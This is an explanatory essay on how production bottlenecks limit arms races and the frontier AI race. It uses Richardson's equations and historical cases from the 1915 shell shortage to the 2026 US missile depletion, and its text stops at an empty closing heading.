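# Physical supply limits and the race to build frontier AI

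## What does it mean for production to limit a race?

Frontier AI is artificial intelligence that is among the most capable of its time. The companies that train it, known as frontier developers, sell software, but making it requires large numbers of processors and memory chips, factories to produce the chips, data centres to house them, power plants to supply the data centres, and trained workers at every stage. Van de Graaf (2025), in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, describes the contest in algorithms as increasingly a contest for energy, chips, land, water and minerals. Funding for these resources can arrive in weeks, but supplying them often takes years. Armies have faced the same problem, as Britain's did when its guns ran short of shells in 1915. If AI developers and states are racing one another, their suppliers may strongly affect how fast they can go.

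Most of this hardware provides compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train, test and run their models. A model is a large network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that determine how strongly those units affect one another. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems, and needs less compute but a lot of human labour. The result is a file of weights, which anyone who has it can copy. Running the finished model is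 called inference, and it uses chips every time somebody asks a question. "Reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, use more. Developers therefore have to divide their chips between making the next model and serving the customers of the last one. A common unit for counting chips is the H100-equivalent, the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip.

### Arms races and the AI race

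Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, defines an arms race as a lasting rivalry between two hostile powers that leads each to acquire military capability in competition with the other. The important part is that each side reacts to the other. Before the First World War, for example, Britain had a policy of keeping a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined, so a rival's new battleship led more or less directly to new British ones. Smith also passes on a warning that the word "race" can mislead, because arms races have no start or finish line as races in athletics do.

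AI competition is called a race in two settings. One is competition among companies, which Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sees as an outright race for market share and investors' cash. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, one of the companies in that race, shares part of this worry. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" and make the risks of AI more acute. The usual term for this is race dynamics, in which each rival speeds up or cuts precautions because it expects the others to do so.

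Discussion of the race between states centers on leadership and security. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, and calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the US policy of denying China advanced chips partly to the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would gain irreversible dominance. If true, that belief gives the AI race a finish line, which arms races lack. It also makes every month matter, which is a reason to treat the belief with some care. The race has not ruled out talks between states, but The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in October that the US president had turned down calls for joint safety work despite progress at a summit with Xi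 Jinping. At home, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the White House's terms to AI companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Some scholars think calling the competition a race does harm. In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compared how officials and internet users in the United States and China talked about DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model caused alarm in Washington in January 2025. DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia chips that met US export rules only because Nvidia had reduced their specifications. American officials took its success as proof that the controls leaked and needed tightening, while Chinese state media took it as proof that the blockade had failed. Liu and Widder conclude that people use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite them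 as evidence of the race. This describes well how a race reinforces itself, but it does not make the race unreal, because a government that talks itself into a race orders the same chips as one with good reasons to compete.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, put the mutual reaction into two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

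dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two sides' armaments, and dx/dt is the rate at which the first side's armaments grow or shrink. The coefficient k measures how strongly that side reacts to its rival's arms, and a measures the fatigue and expense of keeping up its own, which hold it back. The constant g represents grievance, a hostility that would exist even if neither side had any arms; a negative g means goodwill. The values l, b and h are the equivalents of k, a and g for the other side.

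The outcome depends on whether reaction outweighs fatigue. When ab is greater than kl, the two sides settle at a steady level of arms, but when kl is greater than ab, the balance is unstable and both can grow exponentially. For example, if the two rivals are identical and have no grievances, x and y are always equal and the first equation reduces to dx/dt = (k − a)x. If k exceeds a, each side's arms grow in proportion to the amount it already has.

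Richardson tried this on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, reworks his figures and gets a value for k − a of about 0.73 a year. That rate applies only to spending above roughly £195 million, the amount Richardson thought goodwill between the alliances would have covered, which is why total budgets rose by only 45 per cent in four years. The fit is very good, but it rests on four data points.

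Later evidence is less favourable. Smith reports that most surveys of the statistical literature find little support for stable equations of this type, and that even India and Pakistan, one of the better cases, stopped fitting them after 1997, around the time both went nuclear. A deeper problem is that exponential growth looks the same whether rivals are reacting to each other or each is arming for its own reasons. This matters for AI because a company may buy chips in response to a competitor or to meet customers' demand for inference. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, himself called the treatment a caricature, but researchers still build on it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), for example, uses two coupled equations of this family to model a contest between attack and defence. The equations are more useful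 for keeping an argument clear than for forecasting.

### Adding a ceiling

Richardson's equations don't include a limit on production. Fatigue makes a country reluctant to pay for weapons, but a country that is willing to pay gets them at once. Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, called this treatment of cost and supply simplistic, and credited a 1967 model by Caspary with the most elaborate account of how economic burdens slow a race. A much cruder limit is enough here. Let C be the most that a side can add to its stock in a year. Each side then adds the smaller of C and the amount it wants, ky − ax + g.

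Suppose two equal rivals start with stocks of 100 units each, no grievance, and k − a = 0.5 a year. Without a production ceiling, each stock reaches 100 × e^2.5, or about 1,218 units, after five years. A ceiling of 60 units a year for each side changes nothing at first, because each wants to add only 50. It binds after a little over four months, when each stock passes 120 units and each side wants to add more than 60 a year. Each stock then grows linearly by 60 units a year and reaches about 398 at the end of the fifth year. By then each side would like to add 199 units a year.

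| Ceiling on yearly additions | Side A after five years | Side B after five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,218 | 1,218 |
| 60 for both | 398 | 398 |
| 60 for both, growing 30% a year | 716 | 716 |
| 60 for both, doubling every year | 1,218 | 1,218 |
| 60 for A, none for B | 398 | 640 |

The ceiling costs both sides two thirds of the stock they would otherwise have had, yet the gap between them is zero, exactly as before. It also matters less the faster it rises. If capacity grows by 30 per cent a year, the limit still bites, but the stocks end up at 716. If capacity doubles every year, it stays ahead of what the rivals want and might as well not exist. So the size of a production limit on any one day is a poor guide to its effect over five years; the growth rate of capacity says more. (The last row of the table needs separate values for the two coefficients, here k = 0.7 and a = 0.2.)

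### What sets the ceiling

C is a single number in the model, but in practice it results from a long supply chain. Four ideas help in understanding such a chain.

The binding constraint is the input that limits total output. A workshop with a hundred bicycle frames and sixty pairs of wheels can finish sixty bicycles, and another hundred frames would add none. Fifty more pairs of wheels would add forty bicycles, and then frames would become the constraint. Relieving one shortage usually exposes another, so a report that some part is scarce does not show that more of it would raise output.

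Surge capacity is the most that existing factories can produce with extra shifts and staff. A bakery can run its ovens through the night before a holiday, but once they are full around the clock, it needs more ovens to bake more bread. The gap between normal and surge output gives a side some room to respond quickly, but a factory that already runs day and night has none.

Lead time is the time from the decision or the funding to the first delivery. A farmer who decides today to sell more apples has to plant trees and wait years for fruit. Such delays postpone deliveries, but they don't necessarily calm a race. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) shows that they can upset a balance that would otherwise have held. In its model, what a side adds today depends on the stocks both sides had some time ago, and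 the delay covers intelligence work, parliamentary debate and the construction of factories. Beyond a certain delay, the balance becomes unstable, even when fatigue (a) outweighs fear (k). For two equal rivals, that threshold is π/(2(a + k)), or about 1.7 years when a = 0.7 and k = 0.2 a year. The cause is the same as in farming, where orders placed during a shortage arrive after it has passed and everybody then cuts back too far.

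Stock is what a rival already holds, and flow is what it adds each year. When the stock is much larger than the flow, even doubling the flow changes the stock little within a year. Bellany points out that in Richardson's original theory, the rate at which a state acquires arms depends on the stocks that it and its opponent hold. A limit on production restricts only the flow, so each side keeps the chips or missiles it already has. If one side starts far ahead, an equal ceiling on both keeps it ahead for a long time.

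### Three effects of a shortage

People who call a shortage a "brake" on a race may mean any of three effects, and evidence for one is little help in judging the other two.

One effect is a lower overall pace. The second row of the table shows this effect alone, with both rivals much slower and neither ahead. It may matter most to people worried about safety, because it leaves more time to test and correct a system before a stronger one arrives. Amodei also separates pace from relative position when he claims that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead.

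A shortage can also change who leads if the ceilings differ, as in the last row, where A is held to 60 units a year and B has no limit. US export controls on chips aim to create such a difference. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants both export controls and international coordination with China on safety, so he is asking for a slower race and a particular order of finish. These goals can conflict, since a state that expects to lose under an agreement has little reason to sign it. In the last row, B also ends with 640 units instead of the 1,218 it would otherwise have had, because it is reacting to a weaker rival. It is doubtful that a leading AI company would relax in the same way, since it has customers and other competitors to consider.

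A shortage may also change how hard each side wants to race. Richardson's equations can capture only a little of this, because k, a and g never change and, as Fearon observes in *Arming and Arms Races* (2011), the rivals in such models make no choices. A government that sees its rival short of chips may decide it can safely be careful. Or it may buy up the remaining supply while it can, or spend heavily on substitutes. Liu and Widder quote Chinese state media to the effect that American sanctions only force Chinese firms to innovate on their own. Economists study such choices with contest models, in which each side weighs the effort it puts in against its chance of a prize. In Richardson's terms, a shortage that made the rivals race harder would lower C and raise k, so they would build less while trying harder.

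## When has production limited earlier weapons races and wars?

Factory capacity has often limited how fast rivals could arm, but governments willing to pay for new plants have usually raised that limit within a few years. In 1915, shortages of machine tools, fuses and skilled workers limited British shell production. In the years before, limited supplies of gun mountings and armour plate had slowed battleship construction. From 1942, the supply of enriched uranium and plutonium determined how many atomic bombs anyone could build.

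### The shell shortage of 1915

In 1897 the French army adopted a field gun whose barrel slid back on its carriage when it fired, so the crew could fire twenty rounds a minute without aiming again after every shot. *Shells Crisis of 1915* (Strachan, 2016) describes how Europe's other armies hurried to match it. By 1914 most had doubled their ammunition stocks, to between 1,000 and 1,500 rounds per gun. They expected this to last about six months, or five to eight rounds per gun a day. At its top rate, the French gun could fire the whole stock in about an hour. Bigger stocks might have become obsolete before anyone used them, so armies counted on factories to convert quickly to making ammunition once war came.

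In 1914, France ran short of shells within six weeks of going to war, and Britain and Germany ran short by November. Planners had assumed that transport would limit how much a battery fired, since an army on the move can use only the shells it carries or can fetch from nearby. Once trench warfare stopped the front from moving, railways could bring up everything the factories made and the guns had more targets, so production became the limit. The armies also needed high explosive and heavier guns, which are much harder to make, because shrapnel kills men in the open but doesn't destroy earthworks.

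British industry was badly placed to respond. Historic England's *Munitions Factories* describes an arms industry built around the navy, exports and a small army, with state factories and a handful of private firms meeting most of the demand. When the government spread its orders more widely, a backlog built up because the new suppliers lacked machine tools and many skilled men had joined the army. The Western Front Association's *The Munitionette’s First Heavy Shell* lists other things Britain lacked, including forging machines, a chemical industry big enough to make explosives in bulk, and companies able to make precision fuses.

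For months the shortage even limited how much ammunition the army requested. Until mid-1915, the War Office officers who drew up the ammunition programme took the country's limited production capacity into account. By early that summer they were planning for 25 rounds a day per field gun, and by September 1916 for 50.

After a British attack at Aubers Ridge failed on 9 May 1915, *The Times* blamed a lack of high-explosive shells. The Liberal government fell that month, partly over the shortage, and David Lloyd George took charge of a new Ministry of Munitions. The Munitions of War Act, passed in July, banned strikes and lock-outs, made arbitration compulsory, and stopped munitions workers from leaving without their employer's consent. By 1916 the ministry controlled more than 5,000 establishments, according to Arming All Sides' *A Businessman's Organization*. The government also set up over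 200 National Factories. These took time to build, so railway companies made shells in their locomotive works, producing between 1,000 and 5,000 six-inch shells a week by the end of 1915.

New machines still needed people to run them, and a skilled engineer took years to train. The ministry responded with "dilution", splitting skilled jobs into simple steps that women and less-trained men could learn on a short course. The remaining craftsmen supervised the newcomers or checked their work. The unions had guarded these jobs closely, and they agreed only after the government promised to restore the old practices after the war. The government kept its promise, and by the autumn of 1919 industry employed 750,000 fewer women than at the 1918 peak. Dilution reduced the skilled work needed for each shell, which raised output nearly as much as adding skilled workers would have.

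Britain made about half a million shells in 1914, 6 million in 1915, 46 million in 1916 and 76 million in 1917. Many of these were heavy shells, which it had hardly made before the war. But output of ordinary 18-pounder field-gun shells also rose, and by late 1916 three weeks' production matched the whole of 1914, according to The National Archives. The ministry was only partly responsible for the growth, as most of the shells delivered in 1915 came from orders that the War Office had placed before the ministry existed. Strachan dates the completed conversion of industry to 1916, so the limit lasted between one and two years. In the hurry, France made shells in two parts to simplify production, and Germany replaced steel with cast iron. Some shells failed to explode, and others burst in the barrel and killed the crew.

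It is less clear how much the shortage mattered on the battlefield. The British offensive at Neuve Chapelle in March 1915 had also failed, and The National Archives calls the lack of high explosive a scapegoat for a larger tactical failure. Strachan thinks the generals were right that they needed more guns and shells to break the enemy line, though they made the shortage worse by lengthening their bombardments. But a larger supply of shells did not bring a quick victory. By 1916 Britain was making about ninety times as many as in 1914, but German factories were also producing far more than before, and the war went on for two more years.

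### Battleships and the scare of 1909

HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered service in December 1906, was so much more powerful than earlier battleships that Britain and Germany soon measured their naval race mainly in ships of her type. In a March 1909 debate, Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, compared battleships to a manufacturer's machines, whose useful life gets shorter with every improvement in newer ones (Hansard, 1909). Britain's large stock of older ships was therefore losing value, and the number of dreadnoughts it could add each year mattered more.

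*Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, by Seligmann, explains that a dreadnought's heavy guns and their mountings, the complex machinery that carried and aimed them, took longer to build than its hull. For *Dreadnought* herself, they took nearly nine months longer, according to an extract from the journal *Engineering* preserved by the newspaper archive Papers Past. The Admiralty still finished the ship about fourteen months after work on the keel began because, as the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online notes, it used guns and turrets already completed for other ships. Since this method relied on existing stock, it could not speed up a whole fleet.

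McKenna attributed the shortage of guns, mountings and armour to limited peacetime demand. Shipyards and engine works could serve merchant shipping in peacetime, but only navies wanted gun mountings. He told MPs that only two companies, Elswick and Vickers, had supplied the Admiralty's 12-inch mountings (Hansard, 1909).

For years, this didn't worry Britain much, because its industry could build more warships than any rival's, and faster. As Seligmann points out, a British government could wait for another country to order ships, order more of its own, and probably still finish first. Spare capacity and a short lead time made it safe to hold back, and in 1908 Britain ordered only two dreadnoughts.

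German capacity then grew. Between 1903 and 1908 the arms maker Krupp spent more than 28 million marks enlarging its works at Essen. McKenna told MPs that in two years Germany had gone from almost no slipways able to carry a dreadnought to fourteen, with three more under construction. In July 1908 the director of British naval intelligence estimated that Germany would soon be able to lay down eight or nine battleships a year, while the Admiralty estimated that Britain could lay down at most six.

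Capacity alone did not prove that Germany meant to use it. McKenna later said in another answer (Hansard, 1909) that Krupp had needed a large expansion just to deliver the ships in Germany's published programme. The Admiralty was alarmed by news, from the autumn of 1908, that German yards had received contracts for two ships months early and were already gathering materials. Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for Vickers, went to Germany to check. When the Schichau yard in Danzig refused to let him in, he walked out on the sea ice in front of it and saw work under way on a battleship's keel. He also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour and heavy guns, for the second half of 1909. This was about as much as the main British arms firms together used in a year.

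Some of the warnings came from people with a commercial interest. H. H. Mulliner, manager of the Coventry Ordnance Works, had been telling the Admiralty about Krupp since 1906, and a senior officer had asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". The prime minister still heard him on 3 March 1909, according to Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*. Newspapers also made claims about capacity. In May, the Evening Post's *Dreadnoughts* (1909) relayed a London report that Krupp was expanding its yearly capacity from mountings for six dreadnoughts to mountings for eleven.

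McKenna calculated that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts and similar battlecruisers by April 1912, against 16 for Britain. He asked for four new ships and the power to order parts for four more. A popular slogan was "We want eight and we won't wait", and the government eventually ordered all eight.

Germany in fact had ten by the spring of 1912. Seligmann shows that the reports of early contracts were accurate and that the Admiralty sincerely believed them, but the Admiralty drew the wrong conclusion. The German navy said that it had placed the contracts early to get a better price, and that Schichau had started work to keep men it would otherwise have dismissed. This was sensible in a slump, because skilled fitters are hard to replace. The ships were not finished early, because German yards still took 36 to 40 months to build a large warship, partly because the navy kept changing designs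 and partly because armour plate, which came almost entirely from one combine, was usually late. British observers had admired the slipways and gun shops but largely missed the slow delivery of armour, and an estimate of output can be far too high if it leaves out the slowest factory.

Meanwhile, the fear that Germany was enlarging its capacity led Britain to enlarge its own. Hansard's *Supply of Gun Mountings* records McKenna explaining that both mounting firms had ordered new plant in February 1909, before Parliament had voted for any ships, because they knew orders were probable. He also planned a trial order for a third supplier, Coventry. By late May he could tell MPs that the extensions would cover the four extra dreadnoughts. A model with a fixed production limit would leave out this expansion.

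Neither country stopped building for lack of slipways or gun mountings. Germany gave priority to its army from 1912, and the Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships after the war.

### Uranium and plutonium

Shells and battleships used materials that industry already knew how to make, but an atomic bomb needed new ones. About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. It is chemically almost identical to the rest, so a plant has to separate the two by their tiny difference in weight. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so producers irradiate uranium in a reactor and then chemically extract the plutonium that forms.

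In 1942 nobody knew which method of producing fissile material would work at scale, so the American atomic bomb programme pursued several at once. By the end of 1945 it had spent about $2 billion, more than four fifths of it on the uranium plants at Oak Ridge and the plutonium plants at Hanford. About 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. The Hiroshima bomb contained roughly 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and the Nagasaki bomb about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

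The Soviet Union acquired the design for a plutonium bomb much more easily than the plutonium. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb in 1945, which saved time on design. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium ore, build a production reactor, which started up in June 1948, and extract enough plutonium for one bomb before it could test a close copy in August 1949.

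Scarcity also kept the American arsenal small at first. The figures below come from the US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*.

| Year | Weapons in stockpile | Built that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 345 |
| 1956 | 3,692 | 1,379 |
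| 1959 | 12,298 | 7,088 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 5,162 |

Even the early totals may overstate what the United States could have used. In the spring of 1947 it probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled.

Better bomb designs and new plants eased the shortage. Tests in the spring of 1948 proved designs that used uranium and plutonium more efficiently, so the same supply made more bombs. This accounts for part of the jump to 170 weapons in 1949. New plants took longer. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the programme, was already operating all its production facilities at full capacity in 1950. According to the Commission's *Major Activities in Atomic Energy Programs, July-December 1951*, atomic facilities took 3 per cent of all American construction spending in those six months and nearly 2 per cent of the country's construction workers. New uranium plants at Paducah and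 Portsmouth were running by 1954, and two large reactors started at Hanford in 1955.

After that the commission regularly beat its production targets. The stockpile grew by an average of 48 per cent a year between 1950 and 1961, doubling about every 21 months. In 1964 the United States stopped enriching uranium for weapons because it had enough. The arsenal peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to NNSA, the agency now responsible for it. The United States took about thirteen years from the start of the project to get past the worst of the shortage, and less than ten more to reach a surplus.

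### Learning curves and larger economies

Practice can raise a production limit, as new plant can, because workers and managers get better at their jobs. In *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936), the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright showed mathematically that the labour needed per aircraft fell by about 20 per cent every time total output doubled. If the first aircraft takes L hours, the nth takes about L × n^(−0.32). The second then needs 80 per cent of the original labour, the fourth 64 per cent and the hundredth 23 per cent. A factory short of skilled workers can therefore ease the shortage by continuing to produce, though the gains slow because each doubling takes more units than the last.

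The usual example is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel of which American yards built about 2,700 in the Second World War. The first took about eight months to build, and the average later fell to about six weeks. Economists long attributed almost all of this gain to learning from practice. But Peter Thompson, in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), found in archival records that the yards had received much more new equipment than earlier studies assumed. Quality also fell, and some hulls cracked. Learning therefore explains only part of the gain.

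A long war, like learning, favours whoever produces most, whereas a short war depends mostly on the stocks each side already has. *The Economics of World War II* (Mark Harrison and co-authors, 1998) compares the six main powers. Germany and Japan won their early campaigns against richer opponents by striking quickly with the forces they had. Once those opponents survived, their greater production began to affect the outcome. The Allies' combined output was roughly twice that of the Axis in 1942 and three times in 1944.

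A country's wealth mattered as well as its size. Stephen Broadberry and Harrison, in *The Economics of World War I* (2005), stress that richer countries could devote a larger share of their output to the war. Russia had a huge population, but much of it worked on peasant farms, and the state struggled to feed its cities while it armed. Russia left the war after two revolutions, although its side had more people and more output.

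### Whether the limits decided anything

For the major powers, all these limits were temporary, and how long they lasted depended mainly on how long the missing plant took to build. Extra lathes and retrained workers raised shell output within two years, while enrichment plants and reactors took several years each. Governments also had to take on much of the risk. In 1909 the gun-mounting makers expanded only after the Admiralty convinced them that orders were likely, and in 1914 firms wanted guaranteed profits before converting their factories. No private company would have built Oak Ridge on the chance of selling enriched uranium.

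The shortages changed the timing of these rivalries but did not end any of them. That timing could still matter a great deal to anyone fighting or negotiating during a shortage. The British army attacked in 1915 despite a shortage of shells, and the United States entered the Berlin crisis of 1948 with about 50 atomic bombs. The Soviet Union had a workable design four years before it had a weapon, and the United States was the only nuclear power during those years.

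Uranium and plutonium are also the main exception to the rule that production limits are temporary. The superpowers overcame the limit because they could build their own plants. Many other states could now work out a basic bomb design, but they still can't make a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium. Controls on the spread of nuclear weapons therefore concentrate on the plants and equipment that produce these materials. A production limit can last for decades if the countries that have overcome it stop others from getting the means to do the same.

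## Why does it take years to replace missiles when the money is there?

The United States ran into a production limit of its own in 2026. After it attacked Iran with Israel on 28 February, American ships and submarines fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks, cruise missiles with a range of about 1,000 miles, in the 39 days before a ceasefire. The US military had bought an average of 86 a year over the previous decade, according to John's *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran* (2026). The government has since offered manufacturers large sums, including a contract the Army gave Lockheed Martin over the summer for Patriot interceptors, worth up to $58.6 billion according to Army Times. But on current schedules, stocks of the scarcest missiles won't recover until 2029 or later.

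### How much the war used

The size of the missile stocks is secret. The most detailed public estimates come from Mark Cancian and Chris Park at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Their *Last Rounds?* (2026) adds up the missiles delivered over about twenty years, takes off 5 per cent for training and testing, and subtracts those used in earlier campaigns.

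CSIS has revised its estimates several times, especially for THAAD, an interceptor that destroys ballistic missiles at high altitude. In May it estimated that American forces had used 190 to 290 out of about 400, as Altman reports in *Severity Of America's Depleted Advanced Weapons Stockpiles Detailed In New Report* (2026). In July, after fighting had resumed, it estimated that 234 to 278 were left, meaning only 38 per cent had been used. Its update of 10 November raised the share to around half, according to J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026). CNN put the share used at about 80 per cent in August, so the THAAD numbers need some caution. The Patriot estimates have been steadier. CSIS estimated that fewer than 840 remained on 27 July, and in November it still put the share used at two thirds.

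The table gives CSIS's latest estimate for each weapon. Scribner collected most of the replacement dates in *Here's what's at stake if the U.S. really is low on munitions* (September 2026).

| Weapon | Main use | Share of prewar stock used | Back to prewar stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | Striking land targets from ships and submarines | About a third (November) | Late 2030 to early 2031 |
| Patriot | Shooting down missiles and aircraft from the ground | About two thirds (November) | Mid-2029 |
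| THAAD | Shooting down ballistic missiles from the ground | Around half (November) | Mid to late 2029 |
| SM-3 and SM-6 | Shooting down missiles and aircraft from ships | About a third (July) | Early 2029 |
| JASSM | Striking land targets from aircraft | About a third (November) | By mid-2027 |
| Precision Strike Missile | Striking land targets from army launchers | About half (July) | Late 2026 |

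Reuters reported in August that the Army had used nearly all its Precision Strike Missiles, but new ones are arriving quickly because of large earlier orders.

### Where the time goes

In *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* (2026), Cancian and Park divide the lead time for missiles into three parts. Administrative lead time runs from the appropriation to a signed contract, while officials and the company negotiate. Production lead time runs from the contract to the first delivery. Full lot production time runs from the first missile in a year's order to the last.

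For the JASSMs in the budget for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, they expect these parts to take 6, 36 and 11 months, so the last missile would arrive almost four and a half years after the start of the fiscal year. Signing one contract for several years' orders can shorten the administrative part, but production takes far longer. The wait for a first delivery has grown from about 24 months to 36 or more, because orders have outgrown capacity and each new one joins a queue. Cancian told the BBC that the missiles now arriving "were funded in 2023".

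Even a large order for Tomahawk missiles delivers nothing for almost three years. The Navy asked for 785 in fiscal 2027, about nine times the old average of 86 a year. The Pentagon expects the first of them in March 2030, after a production lead time of 34 months, which implies a contract in about May 2027. Until then the Navy will receive only missiles it ordered earlier, and Raytheon, the manufacturer, has recently made fewer than 200 a year. Cancian and Park estimate that the new order, if Congress approves it, will finish replacing the missiles fired at Iran by late 2030. At the old average, replacing them would take almost twelve years.

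### Why the factories can't just speed up

Pentagon budget documents list three production rates for each missile. The minimum sustaining rate is the slowest that keeps a production line running continuously. The economical rate is what a factory makes with one eight-hour shift a day, five days a week. The maximum rate, or surge capacity, is what it can make by adding shifts but using only the tooling already in place.

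Lockheed Martin already makes THAAD interceptors at the maximum rate, 96 a year, and needs new buildings and tooling to reach its goal of 400. Patriot output is about 650 a year, and Lockheed expects to reach the official maximum of 2,000 only by 2030, which suggests that the official maximum is a poor guide to how quickly a factory can reach it. The company has to hire and train people, and its suppliers have to expand as well. In late November, nine months after the war began, John still put output at about 600 Patriots and fewer than 200 Tomahawks a year.

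Much of the delay comes from suppliers. Cancian told the Associated Press that part of the difficulty was getting a complicated network of subcontractors to increase production, since they make very novel components (Finley, *U.S. will need years to replenish stockpiles of advanced weapons*, 2026). Solid-fuel rocket motors are a long-standing worry because by 2017 only two American companies made most of them, down from six two decades earlier. Restarting a closed production line also takes time. Raytheon had stopped making the Stinger, a small anti-aircraft missile, before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Its chief executive said restarting would take at least 18 months because engineers had to redesign some of the electronics and the seeker head, the part that finds the target (Heritage Foundation).

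These factories are small because the Pentagon wanted them small. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* (2026) traces the decision to the end of the Cold War, when planners began preparing for two short regional wars instead of a long one against the Soviet Union. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, told industry executives to merge or diversify, and the number of main aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to 5. Officials regarded spare capacity as waste. The services also often cut missile orders in their yearly budgets to pay for something else, because a ship or aircraft is visible for thirty years while a missile sits in a bunker.

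The JASSM is the best evidence that past orders matter. American aircraft fired more than 1,100 of them in the war, at least as many as the number of Tomahawks fired. The JASSM stock should still recover within about a year of the May estimate, while the Tomahawk stock should take more than four years. The Air Force had bought nearly 500 JASSMs a year for a decade, so the factory was already running at its maximum rate and large deliveries were on the way.

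### Shells for Ukraine

American output of 155 mm artillery shells has also grown more slowly than the Army planned, even though a shell is far simpler than a missile. The United States sent Ukraine over a million shells in the first year of the war, according to 19FortyFive's *Putin Is Smiling* (2023). The Army was making about 14,000 a month when Russia invaded, and set a target of 100,000 a month by October 2025. In mid-2025 it was making about 40,000, nearly three times the original rate after more than three years. Britain, by comparison, made twelve times as many shells in 1915 as in 1914. The Army also gave General Dynamics $533 million to build an artillery plant, which had produced nothing when Defense One reported on it in August 2026.

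The Government Accountability Office's *DOD Munitions* (2026) found another problem: the Pentagon had no overall plan linking production to the munitions it needs, and its total requirement had not driven the increase in shell production. Without such a plan, the auditors warned, the services could buy more of some munitions than they need. This danger is familiar when deliveries take years, because officials may order most heavily whatever ran short in the last war. Cancian and Park add that a few years of frenzied buying won't create surge capacity for the next war.

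### Allies in the queue

These factories also supply American allies. About half of all new Patriot missiles go abroad, and 17 other countries and Ukraine want them. By mid-August American forces had fired more than 1,500, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). At 650 a year, replacing that many would take a little over two years if the United States kept every missile, and more than four and a half if it continued to export half.

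The quickest way to refill American stocks is to delay deliveries to other buyers. Earlier budget documents showed no THAAD deliveries to the United States between August 2023 and April 2027. The latest schedules show interceptors arriving throughout 2026, although production was already at its maximum. Cancian and Park infer that officials moved American orders ahead of foreign ones, including 360 interceptors that Saudi Arabia ordered in 2017 and has only partly received. This increases American deliveries without increasing the world's supply.

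Japan has reportedly been told that its 400 Tomahawks may arrive late, even though it has finished modifying a destroyer to fire them. Switzerland has threatened to buy a different air-defence system. In May the acting Navy secretary told the Senate that the United States was pausing arms sales to Taiwan to make sure it had enough munitions for the war with Iran. Rationing saves time, but some of the delays fall on the countries that the United States would most want to be well armed in a conflict with China.

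### Cheaper weapons

Many analysts think the answer is to buy large numbers of simpler weapons. An ordinary bomb with a guidance kit costs less than $100,000 and delivers the same 1,000-pound payload as a $2.6 million JASSM, with similar accuracy. LUCAS, a new American attack drone copied from an Iranian design, costs about $35,000 and flies roughly 500 miles. For the price of one JASSM, the Air Force could buy 74 LUCAS drones, which together would carry almost three times as much explosive. In May the Pentagon announced agreements to buy 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles, which Small Wars Journal's *Part 4* (2026) called "a good start".

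But each LUCAS carries only a 40-pound warhead, and 74 small explosions can't damage a bunker the way one large one can. To drop the guided bombs, an aircraft has to fly close to its target. That became possible over Iran once American forces had destroyed much of its air defence. China's defences are much more extensive, and the United States might not gain control of the air there for a long time, if at all. There is also no cheap way to stop a ballistic missile. CSIS finds no good substitute for Patriot, THAAD and the Standard Missiles, which are the scarcest weapons of all. Cheap drones and rockets can save interceptors by stopping enemy drones, so they help most where the enemy's weapons are also simple.

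### A shortage felt elsewhere

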